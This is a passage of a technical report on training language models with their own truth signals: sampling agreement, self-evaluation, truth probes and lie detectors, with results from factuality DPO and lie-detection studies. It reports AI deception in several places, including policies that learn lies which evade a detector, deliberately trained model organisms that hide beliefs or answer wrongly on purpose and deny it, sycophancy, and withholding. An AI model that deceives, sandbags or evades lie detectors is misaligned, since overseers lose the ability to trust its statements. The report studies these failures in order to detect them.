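# Training language models on their own confidence and truth signals

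## What these methods do and four ways they can turn out

Training a language model on its own confidence and truth signals means deciding which outputs to encourage in further training by using evidence the model already carries about whether a statement is true. For example, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample biography in which a model calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a "renowned flutist". Suppose we ask the same model a question from the paper, "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", twenty times, and it answers "cello" seventeen times, "violin" twice and "flute" once. Most of the model's answers would then contradict the biography it wrote.

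The twenty answers are an internal signal, meaning a quantity that comes from the model itself and is evidence that a statement is true, or that the model represents it as true. Internal signals are attractive because collecting them doesn't require an encyclopedia, and outside checking is slow. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional takes about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, and that checking 505 of them costs about $2,000. In some settings nobody can check at all. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples a model that knows more than its overseers and a model's private knowledge of its own goals.

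### Why a statement and an internal signal come apart

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. It rewards the model for giving high probability to the text's exact wording, whether or not the text is true. Tian and colleagues give the example of the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" A model that nearly always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) is enormous whenever the text gives the answer in other words. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, has a much smaller loss. Training therefore leaves some probability on wrong answers. When the model writes a biography, it samples once from these probabilities, so it can write "flutist" even when "cello" has most of the probability.

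Cleaner text would not remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pre-training on error-free text still pushes a model towards falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In a simplified setting, the rate of such falsehoods is at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Their more general proof turns any language model into a judge of validity, which accepts a text if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and it yields

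$$\text{rate of false outputs} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{rate of misjudged texts}.$$

The inequality holds when plausible errors far outnumber valid texts and the model is roughly calibrated. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Under these conditions, producing a true statement is harder than recognising one, which gives some reason to hope that a model will judge statements more reliably than it produces them. But the proof only covers telling valid texts from randomly chosen errors, and a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to spot than random ones.

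Later stages can widen the gap. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who choose between models on such scores therefore favor models that guess. If each wrong answer lost L points, answering would raise the average score only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three points.

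In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. As Cundy and Gleave (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, this favours answers that appear correct, whether or not they are. Raters also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), people and reward models tended to prefer truthful answers, but sometimes favoured a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake.

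*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn from such choices that agreement is good, and how optimising against that reward model then makes a language model agree with false premises more often. For example, if a user praises Yo-Yo Ma's flute playing, the model may reply as if he played the flute rather than the cello. It is less clear how widely reward models learn this rule from real preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the pressure to agree is concentrated in parts of the data that vary with the dataset and the subject, and that it is often strongest where agreement was the appropriate response.

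### Three families of internal signal

Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. In the version that Tian and colleagues use, a second language model splits a biography into single claims and rewrites each claim as a question. The model under study answers each question twenty times, a program groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the share of the largest group becomes the score. A vague question can lower the score, since a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might divide its answers between "cello" and "basketball" even if it has no doubt about the instrument. The score also doesn't depend on whether the original claim belongs to the largest group. If the biography called him a flutist and seventeen of the twenty answers were "cello", the claim would still score 17/20, or 85%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of low agreement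 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

In self-evaluation, the trainer asks the model about the statement. The prompt contains the sentence "Yo-Yo Ma is a renowned flutist" and a question such as "Is this statement true?", and the signal is the probability the model gives to "true" as its next word. This takes one question, whereas sampling agreement takes twenty answers, and it scores the claim in the text, so this statement gets a low score if the model recognises the mistake. In a variant, Wang and colleagues show a model a transcript, ask whether the assistant in it makes any factually inaccurate statements, and have the model answer with a score from 1 to 100. They try the question as a follow-up within the same conversation and as a question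 about a quoted transcript, and in one version they tell the model that the assistant is another instance of itself.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect some property, such as falsehood, from these activations instead of from the model's words. Cundy and Gleave's probe takes the activations h of a middle layer at the end of the response and computes σ(w·h + b), where w and b are weights and an offset learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) interpret such an output as the model's belief, or degree of uncertainty, about the property. Their labels come from a stronger model with web search, which marks claims as supported or hallucinated, while Cundy and Gleave label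 as deceptive any response that the earlier conversation directly contradicts. Neither set of labels records what the model believed, so interpreting the probe's output as belief is an inference.

A lie detector is a probe or other classifier that flags statements the model represents as false. It gives each statement a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a statement counts as a lie. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truthful statements that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to want a low FPR, because false alarms cost money to review, and to accept a lower TPR in exchange, which lets more lies through. How well any of these signals tracks truth depends on the model and the question.

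### From a signal to a training target

A signal can steer training as a reward, a number r(x, y) for each response y to a prompt x, or through preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt with a mark on the better one. Tian and colleagues make pairs by sampling several biographies of one person, averaging the claim scores within each, and marking the biography with the higher average as the preferred one in every pairing. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, less any ties. The usual objective for reinforcement learning on language models is then expected reward minus β times KL divergence:

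$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_θ is the policy, the model being trained, and θ is its adjustable weights; π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over prompts x from a collection 𝒟 and over responses y that the policy writes. The reference model π_ref is usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. It is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same prompts and responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets how heavily drift is penalized. If the policy has made a response ten times as probable as it was under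 the reference, the log ratio is log 10, about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 units of reward. Without this KL penalty, a policy tends to exploit quirks of the reward function that are unrelated to the behaviour the trainer wanted.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the objective from fixed pairs, without a separate reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training minimises

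$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

with σ the same squeezing function as in the probe. The quantity falls when the policy, measured against the reference, gains more probability on the preferred response than on the rejected one. The policy writes nothing during this process.

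In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates new responses throughout training. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, and a reward function scores them. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable, while the KL penalty discourages large changes to the model. Because the model tries its own responses, it can discover ones that are missing from the fixed dataset DPO would use. But GRPO reinforces whatever scores well, including responses that score well because the signal is wrong about them.

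When the signal is a probe, the trainer must also choose which model's activations the probe reads. Prasad and colleagues, like Cundy and Gleave, use a copy of the model frozen before training. The copy processes the policy's text and the probe reads the copy's activations, so training can change the score only by changing the text.

### Four outcomes

Training that raises the score can lead to any of four kinds of behaviour, which the question about Yo-Yo Ma's instrument can illustrate.

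| Outcome | Answer the model represents as true | Answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting | cello | "He plays the cello." |
| Withholding | cello | "He is a celebrated musician." |
| Reinforced error | violin | "He plays the violin, without question." |
| Detector evasion | cello | "He plays the flute", which the detector scores as truthful |

Honest reporting means the model states what it represents as true and says when it is unsure. If the twenty samples had split evenly between "cello" and "viola", an honest report would have to mention the doubt.

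Withholding means that the model raises its score by making fewer, vaguer or no claims, even when it could have made correct ones. Averaging the score over claims can reward this. If a biography has eight claims that score 0.9 and two that score 0.4, its average is 0.8. Deleting the two weak claims raises the average to 0.9, even if both were true. Saying "I don't know" is honest when the model's answers vary widely, but it is withholding when the model answers "cello" seventeen times in twenty.

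In a reinforced error, the output agrees with the internal signal, but the signal is wrong and training entrenches the mistake. Repeated sampling cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. A lie detector also misses the error, because the model represents the falsehood as true.

Detector evasion means that the model states falsehoods that the detector scores as truthful. Training rewards this if raters like the falsehoods. Cundy and Gleave note that in their set-up, the best-scoring policy is still a deceptive one as long as its lies get past the detector. This is the outcome people fear when they cite Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim et al., 2026) distinguishes evasion that arises in a model's activations from evasion that arises in its text.

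Some papers, including Cundy and Gleave's, use "evasion" to mean detector evasion. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in its everyday sense of avoiding the question, to describe models that will not commit themselves under pressure. This report calls that behavior "withholding" and the first "detector evasion".

### Honesty and accuracy

A reinforced error and a detector evasion can be the same false sentence. Telling them apart requires distinguishing honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues assess honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. A model that represents Yo-Yo Ma as a violinist and says so is honest but inaccurate. If it represents him as a cellist but says he plays the flute, its belief is accurate but its statement is dishonest. *Representation Engineering* (2023) similarly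 distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest one, which asserts what it thinks is true. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) also requires an honest model to know the limits of its own knowledge.

All of this requires a definition of what a model believes. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt presses it to lie, if that answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. If the replies conflict, they record no belief. Definitions of lying vary too. For Ren and colleagues, a model lies only if it intends someone to accept the false statement. Wang and colleagues drop that condition and count any statement the model believes to be false, but exclude genuine errors. So a model that answers "flute" because the user requested a wrong answer has lied only under the second definition.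 Wang and colleagues also include cases where the model generally knows better but is momentarily confused. That would make the flutist in the biography a lie, though nothing about it suggests an attempt to deceive.

A model may also have no single belief to find. Wang and colleagues allow that a model can hold one view in one context and a contrary view in another, with neither being its real view. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. In that case, the difference between a reinforced error and detector evasion is also undefined.

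## Choosing an internal signal and checking that it tracks truth

A trainer can measure whether an internal signal scores true statements above false ones without settling what the model believes. How well a signal separates them depends on what it measures. Sampling agreement measures how stable an answer is, self-evaluation measures the same model's judgment of that answer, and a probe measures whatever separated the two groups of examples in its training set.

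### Stable, sure and wrong

Shared misconceptions are the clearest example of an error that repeated sampling can't expose. Many people believe that humans use only ten percent of their brains, and a model that learned this misconception from its training text may repeat it in all twenty samples, for an agreement score of 100%. Self-evaluation is unlikely to help, because the same model will probably rate the statement as true, and the two signals would then agree only because both reflect the same misconception.

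*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines errors to which a model gives a probability of at least 95%. In one class of these errors by instruction-tuned models, more than 68% persisted through ten new samples. The paper also measures how well different signals separate confident correct answers from confident wrong ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Agreement between samples scored 0.535 on Mistral-7B and 0.516 on Qwen-8B, barely better than guessing. The entropy of the final layer, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, scored 0.686 and 0.732, which still means misordering more than a quarter of the pairs. Agreement probably does better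 when the test includes hesitant answers, because those answers vary between samples.

Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that methods for detecting hallucinations detect consistency rather than correctness. They also find that consistency depends on the prompt. On benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, more than half of the results were inconsistent across prompts. Twenty samples from one prompt can therefore overstate how stable an answer is, so a trainer who uses agreement among samples should also vary the wording of the question.

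### The idea that models know what they know

Much of the hope for self-evaluation goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, even on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. So a model that repeats a misconception when writing freely may be less confident in it when the right answer is among the options. However, the result was sensitive to format, as replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

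Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability they gave to "true" usually stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Putting twenty examples in the prompt improved calibration, and the models judged short answers better after seeing five of their own samples. For models of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to judge than answers from larger ones. A model's own mistakes may be hard for it to catch because they are borderline cases under its own standard for a valid answer.

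In another experiment, they trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.853 on LAMBADA and to 0.752 on the mathematics problems, which were still absent from training. A signal that works on one kind of question may therefore need new training data to work on another.

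Later measurements have mostly found that models are better calibrated after pre-training than after the training that follows. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and compares the size of the groups with accuracy, in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models, which have only been through pre-training, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with less than a billion parameters. Post-training could make models miscalibrated, and so could step-by-step reasoning. Base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered directly became miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

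*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. It measures expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. The formatting that chat systems put around messages added another 2.7% to the error.

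Some of the damage may be repairable. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but flattening its probabilities with a single temperature setting largely fixed the problem on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no such adjustment can fix. Flattening also can't help if the signal fails to rank correct answers above wrong ones, and the evidence on ranking from recent models is less encouraging. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 usually stated lower confidence in hallucinated answers than in correct ones. But their confidence in hallucinated answers often remained high, and in one DeepSeek configuration the two averages were nearly identical.

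### What a probe learns from its examples

A probe can rank answers better than the same model's written judgement does, but the probe's training examples determine what it ranks them by. If the true answer is also the answer the prompt asks for in every example, the labels "true" and "requested" are identical, and no amount of such data can separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that probes trained this way fail when the true answer differs from the requested one, while a probe trained on a mixture of cases reads the truth perfectly from the same activations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges a related problem: a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, which would be a serious flaw when the statement is a common misconception.

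One way to avoid misleading labels is to use none. Burns and colleagues (2023) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which starts from pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It feeds the model's activations for the two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, to a probe p and adjusts the probe to minimise the sum over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

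The left-hand term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The right-hand term is small when one of the probabilities is near zero, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The method assumes that few features other than knowledge have this structure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, can give zero loss. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The left-hand term becomes (h − h)² and the right-hand term becomes min{h, 1 − h}², and both are zero.

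The proof shows that such a probe would score perfectly but doesn't show that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews that a probe was meant to sort into positive and negative. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the prompt said that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies but performed well on other topics. Other unsupervised methods mostly classified the texts about companies correctly.

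Burns had already offered a possible reply in 2022, suggesting that a model may contain several features that resemble truth, but few enough that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. They concede that their probes may not have detected Alice's opinion itself. A probe that only checked whether the word "positive" appeared in both places would give the same results, but it would not be a truth probe either.

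In the same experiments, a probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so labels are the safer choice for a trainer who can get them. But labels become scarce where outside checking fails. Even with labels, it is worth using Farquhar and colleagues' test, which involves inserting an irrelevant opinion into the prompt and checking that the scores don't follow it.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained liars

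A lie detector has a harder task than a truth probe, because it must also separate lies from honest mistakes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI, 2026) argues that this is possible because a model needs a consistent internal representation of the truth to conceal it strategically, and a probe could read that representation. It adds that a simple probe may pick out the wrong feature, and that researchers know little about how well probes generalise.

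In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive. They gave a model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. They cut off the end of each statement, so the probe's input included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that would make it true or false. This instruction-pair probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealed insider trading, but it sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

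The broadest comparison so far is by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, at the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested four detectors:

- An instruction-pair probe built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method.
- A "did you lie?" probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers that question about its previous message.
- An unrelated-questions classifier, which asks fifty yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks for a pattern in the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".
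- A chain-of-thought judge, for which GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's written reasoning and its answer and rates from 0 to 10 how likely a lie is. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

To test prompted lying, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying. The reasons to lie included pressure, role-play and direct orders. They tested 31 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on about 5,000 samples each. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge's trend may partly reflect its reliance on written reasoning, since it scored close to chance on Llama 3.3 70B and other models that don't reason at length before they answer.

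Lies that a model is prompted to tell may differ from lies it has been trained to tell. Researchers study trained lying with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour. However, Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most existing model organisms believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to deny a secret may have simply learned to deny it automatically. Some base models also report their own behaviour unreliably. When asked about four behaviours it had never been trained to show, Llama 3.3 70B said it had them on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

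The researchers therefore trained 13 new model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind believes that the user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong in English and denies doing so. The models state the hidden belief in their reasoning, and the researchers checked that it also influenced unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine endings when it translates her sentences into French. The models with a gender secret acted on it in 60% of such tests when trained from one base model and 78% when trained from the other.

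The detectors' scores on prompted and trained lying were as follows. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of truthful statements that the detector does not flag, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
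| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the trained liars. Part of its advantage comes from the training data, because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. Any method of verifying what a model believes is also a way to detect its lies, so a test with verified beliefs will tend to contain lies that at least one method can catch.

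The drops in the table have different causes. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still at chance when the researchers produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, so they don't generalise to that kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, so its drop on the trained version probably comes from the training. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to train on a probe, because it suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a detector even when it doesn't reward evasion. However, the evidence comes from two closely related models and one way of producing lies.

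### Different lies need different probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the part of the response. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, and none of the other three explained more than 3%. They then wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained on the original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

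The last figure is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the probes after seeing the results. For a fairer test, they generated new data for 16 kinds of deception and used the probe designed for each kind. The designed probe beat the original in 12 cases, but was among the three best probes in only 8. The gains were also uneven. On a dataset in which a model under pressure misstates facts it knows, the original probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one example from this dataset, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, and the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have responded to the model stepping out of a role that called for a lie.

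Results conflict on whether more varied training data can replace a set of specialised probes. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instructions, and its median balanced accuracy across their models was 0.81, against 0.84 for the original. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that on Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth often transfer to others but miss sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and identifies the make-up of the training data as the main difference between the probes. A sensible starting point is to include in the probe's training data the kinds of lies that the planned training is likely to encourage,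 which for RLHF would certainly include sycophantic ones.

### Setting the threshold

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but training uses only one. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them lies, and a trainer can set the detector to either of two thresholds.

| Threshold | Lies caught | Lies missed | Truths wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: FPR 0.1%, TPR 68% | 68 | 32 | about 1 |
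| Lenient: FPR 1%, TPR 91% | 91 | 9 | 9 |

An FPR of 1% produces nine false alarms from the 900 truthful answers. At the strict threshold, almost every flagged answer is a lie, but a third of the lies go unflagged. The lenient threshold misses far fewer lies. The strict threshold saves reviewing time. In training, however, each missed lie gets the same score as a truthful answer, and Cundy and Gleave found that the TPR affects whether the trained policy becomes honest or evasive.

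The balance also depends on how common lies are. If 10 of the 1,000 answers were lies, instead of 100, the lenient threshold would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10 truths, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes. The strict threshold would catch about 7 lies and wrongly flag 1 truth.

Small details in how a threshold is set can change the result considerably. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (words or pieces of words), although the detector classifies a whole response by its average score. Setting the threshold from whole responses lowered the TPR on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

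### Checks to run before training

The trainer should use AUROC to measure how well the signal ranks true answers above false ones, using answers with trustworthy labels, and report it separately for confident answers and for each subject, since a good average can hide the model's misconceptions. The labels also need checking. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model review one public lie-detection dataset, its judgments differed from 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels.

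*Calibration.* A signal can rank answers perfectly and still be overconfident about all of them. This does little harm if training uses only the order of two responses, as with preference pairs. It matters if the trainer averages scores over claims, rewards the score itself or wants the model to state its confidence. Expected calibration error is one way to check calibration.

To measure the true positive rate (TPR) at a chosen false positive rate (FPR), the trainer should set the threshold on one set of truthful answers and measure both rates on separate data. A very low FPR takes a lot of data to confirm. For 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, the trainer needs about 3,000 truthful answers with no false alarms.

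*The policy's own outputs.* Many probes learn from statements that people wrote or that researchers inserted as the model's responses, and a probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly in a chat. Cooney and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on ordinary instruction-following responses. On models trained to lie, the instruction-pair probe then had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, because it usually ranked lies above truths but its threshold was in the wrong place. The trainer should therefore sample new responses from the policy on the prompts that training will use, label them and measure all three quantities again. Training changes those responses, so the trainer also needs new samples and labels at later stages.

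## Preference tuning on the model's own confidence

Once a signal has passed these checks, a trainer can use it to rank a model's responses and then train the model on the ranking. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 on Llama models with 7 billion parameters, using sampling agreement as the signal and DPO as the training method.

### From twenty answers to a preference pair

In detail, the procedure has five steps:

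1. The model writes several responses to each prompt. For training, there were ten short biographies of each of 296 people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
2. GPT-3.5 lists the claims in each response and turns each into a question. "She married Bill Clinton", for example, becomes "Who did Hillary Clinton marry?"
3. Llama-1 answers each question twenty times, and a program groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring very common ones. The largest group's share is the claim's score.
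4. Ranking the responses to each prompt by their average claim score gives up to 13,320 preference pairs for biographies and 13,500 for medicine.
5. The policy learns to imitate all the sampled responses, good and bad, and then trains on the pairs with DPO.

This example uses two short biographies, with invented text and numbers. Biography A is "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist. He was born in Paris and studied at Harvard." Biography B is "Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist. He was born in Paris and gave his first concert at the age of nine."

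| Biography | Claim | Question | Most common answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | He is a cellist | What instrument does he play? | cello, 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| A | He was born in Paris | In what city was he born? | Paris, 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| A | He studied at Harvard | What university did he attend? | Harvard, 12 of 20 | 0.60 |
| B | He is a flutist | What instrument does he play? | cello, 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
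| B | He was born in Paris | In what city was he born? | Paris, 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| B | He gave his first concert at nine | How old was he at his first concert? | seven, 3 of 20 | 0.15 |

Biography A averages 0.75 and B averages 0.60, so DPO trains the model towards A. That is the right choice, but B scored lower because of the concert, not the flute. If B had stopped after "Paris", it would have averaged 0.825, and DPO would have trained the model towards B instead.

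Scoring only the questions can still work, because a model that answers "cello" 85% of the time will usually write "cello" in a biography too. If the model is calibrated, the score is a fair estimate of how often its claims on that question are right. But scoring only the questions means that training should mainly affect which subjects the model brings up. The model can raise its average score by no longer mentioning first concerts, without getting better at dating them.

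### Counting the claims that disappeared

The table gives the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per response about people and conditions that were not in the training data. The supervised baseline is the model after it was trained to imitate the sampled responses but before DPO. The last column gives results for a variant that scores each claim by whether Wikipedia supports it.

| Task and model | Supervised baseline | Trained on confidence | Trained on Wikipedia scores |
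|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Llama-1 | 13.78 correct, 12.16 incorrect | 10.59 correct, 2.94 incorrect | 14.81 correct, 3.75 incorrect |
| Biographies, Llama-2 | 12.19 correct, 5.19 incorrect | 11.31 correct, 2.06 incorrect | 17.06 correct, 2.00 incorrect |
| Medical questions, Llama-1 | 10.75 correct, 6.31 incorrect | 12.31 correct, 6.88 incorrect | 10.88 correct, 4.50 incorrect |
| Medical questions, Llama-2 | 11.75 correct, 6.75 incorrect | 11.41 correct, 4.80 incorrect | 12.53 correct, 3.47 incorrect |

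Training on confidence cut Llama-1's biographies from about 26 claims to 13.5. Of the 12.4 claims removed, 9.2 were errors and 3.2 were correct. Deleting the same number at random would have removed nearly six errors and more than six correct claims, so the training selectively removed errors. By these counts, the share of correct claims rose from 53% to 78%, and it would have reached 82% if all 13.78 of the original correct claims had remained.

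Llama-2 lost fewer correct claims. Its biographies had 3.1 fewer errors and 0.9 fewer correct claims, and its medical answers had 1.95 fewer errors and 0.34 fewer correct claims. Llama-1's medical answers instead gained 1.56 correct claims and 0.57 errors, which raised the share of correct claims slightly, from 63% to 64%.

Whether these trades are worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If one error does as much harm as L correct claims do good, training on confidence improves Llama-1's biographies when L is above 0.35, because it removes 9.22 errors but also about 3.2 correct claims (3.2 / 9.22 ≈ 0.35). Most readers of a biography would accept that. For Llama-1's medical answers, the training helps only if L is below 2.7, so a reader who considers a medical error three times as important as a correct claim would be better off with the model without this training.

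These are net counts, so they can't show whether the training deleted a false claim or corrected it. The sample outputs include corrections. The supervised baseline wrote that the businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, while the confidence-trained model gave his actual birthplace, Aden. But that model also dated Greta Gerwig's film *Lady Bird* to 2012, five years too early.

Tian and colleagues also trained Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF. Its biographies then had 1.9 more correct claims and 1.6 fewer errors, while its medical answers had 0.7 more correct claims and 0.2 more errors. So the method doesn't always shorten responses, and the starting model seems to matter. In every experiment, the twenty answers came from Llama-1, so the Llama-2 models trained on an older model's confidence instead of their own. Only the Llama-1 results strictly test whether a model can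 learn from its own confidence.

### Confidence compared with Wikipedia

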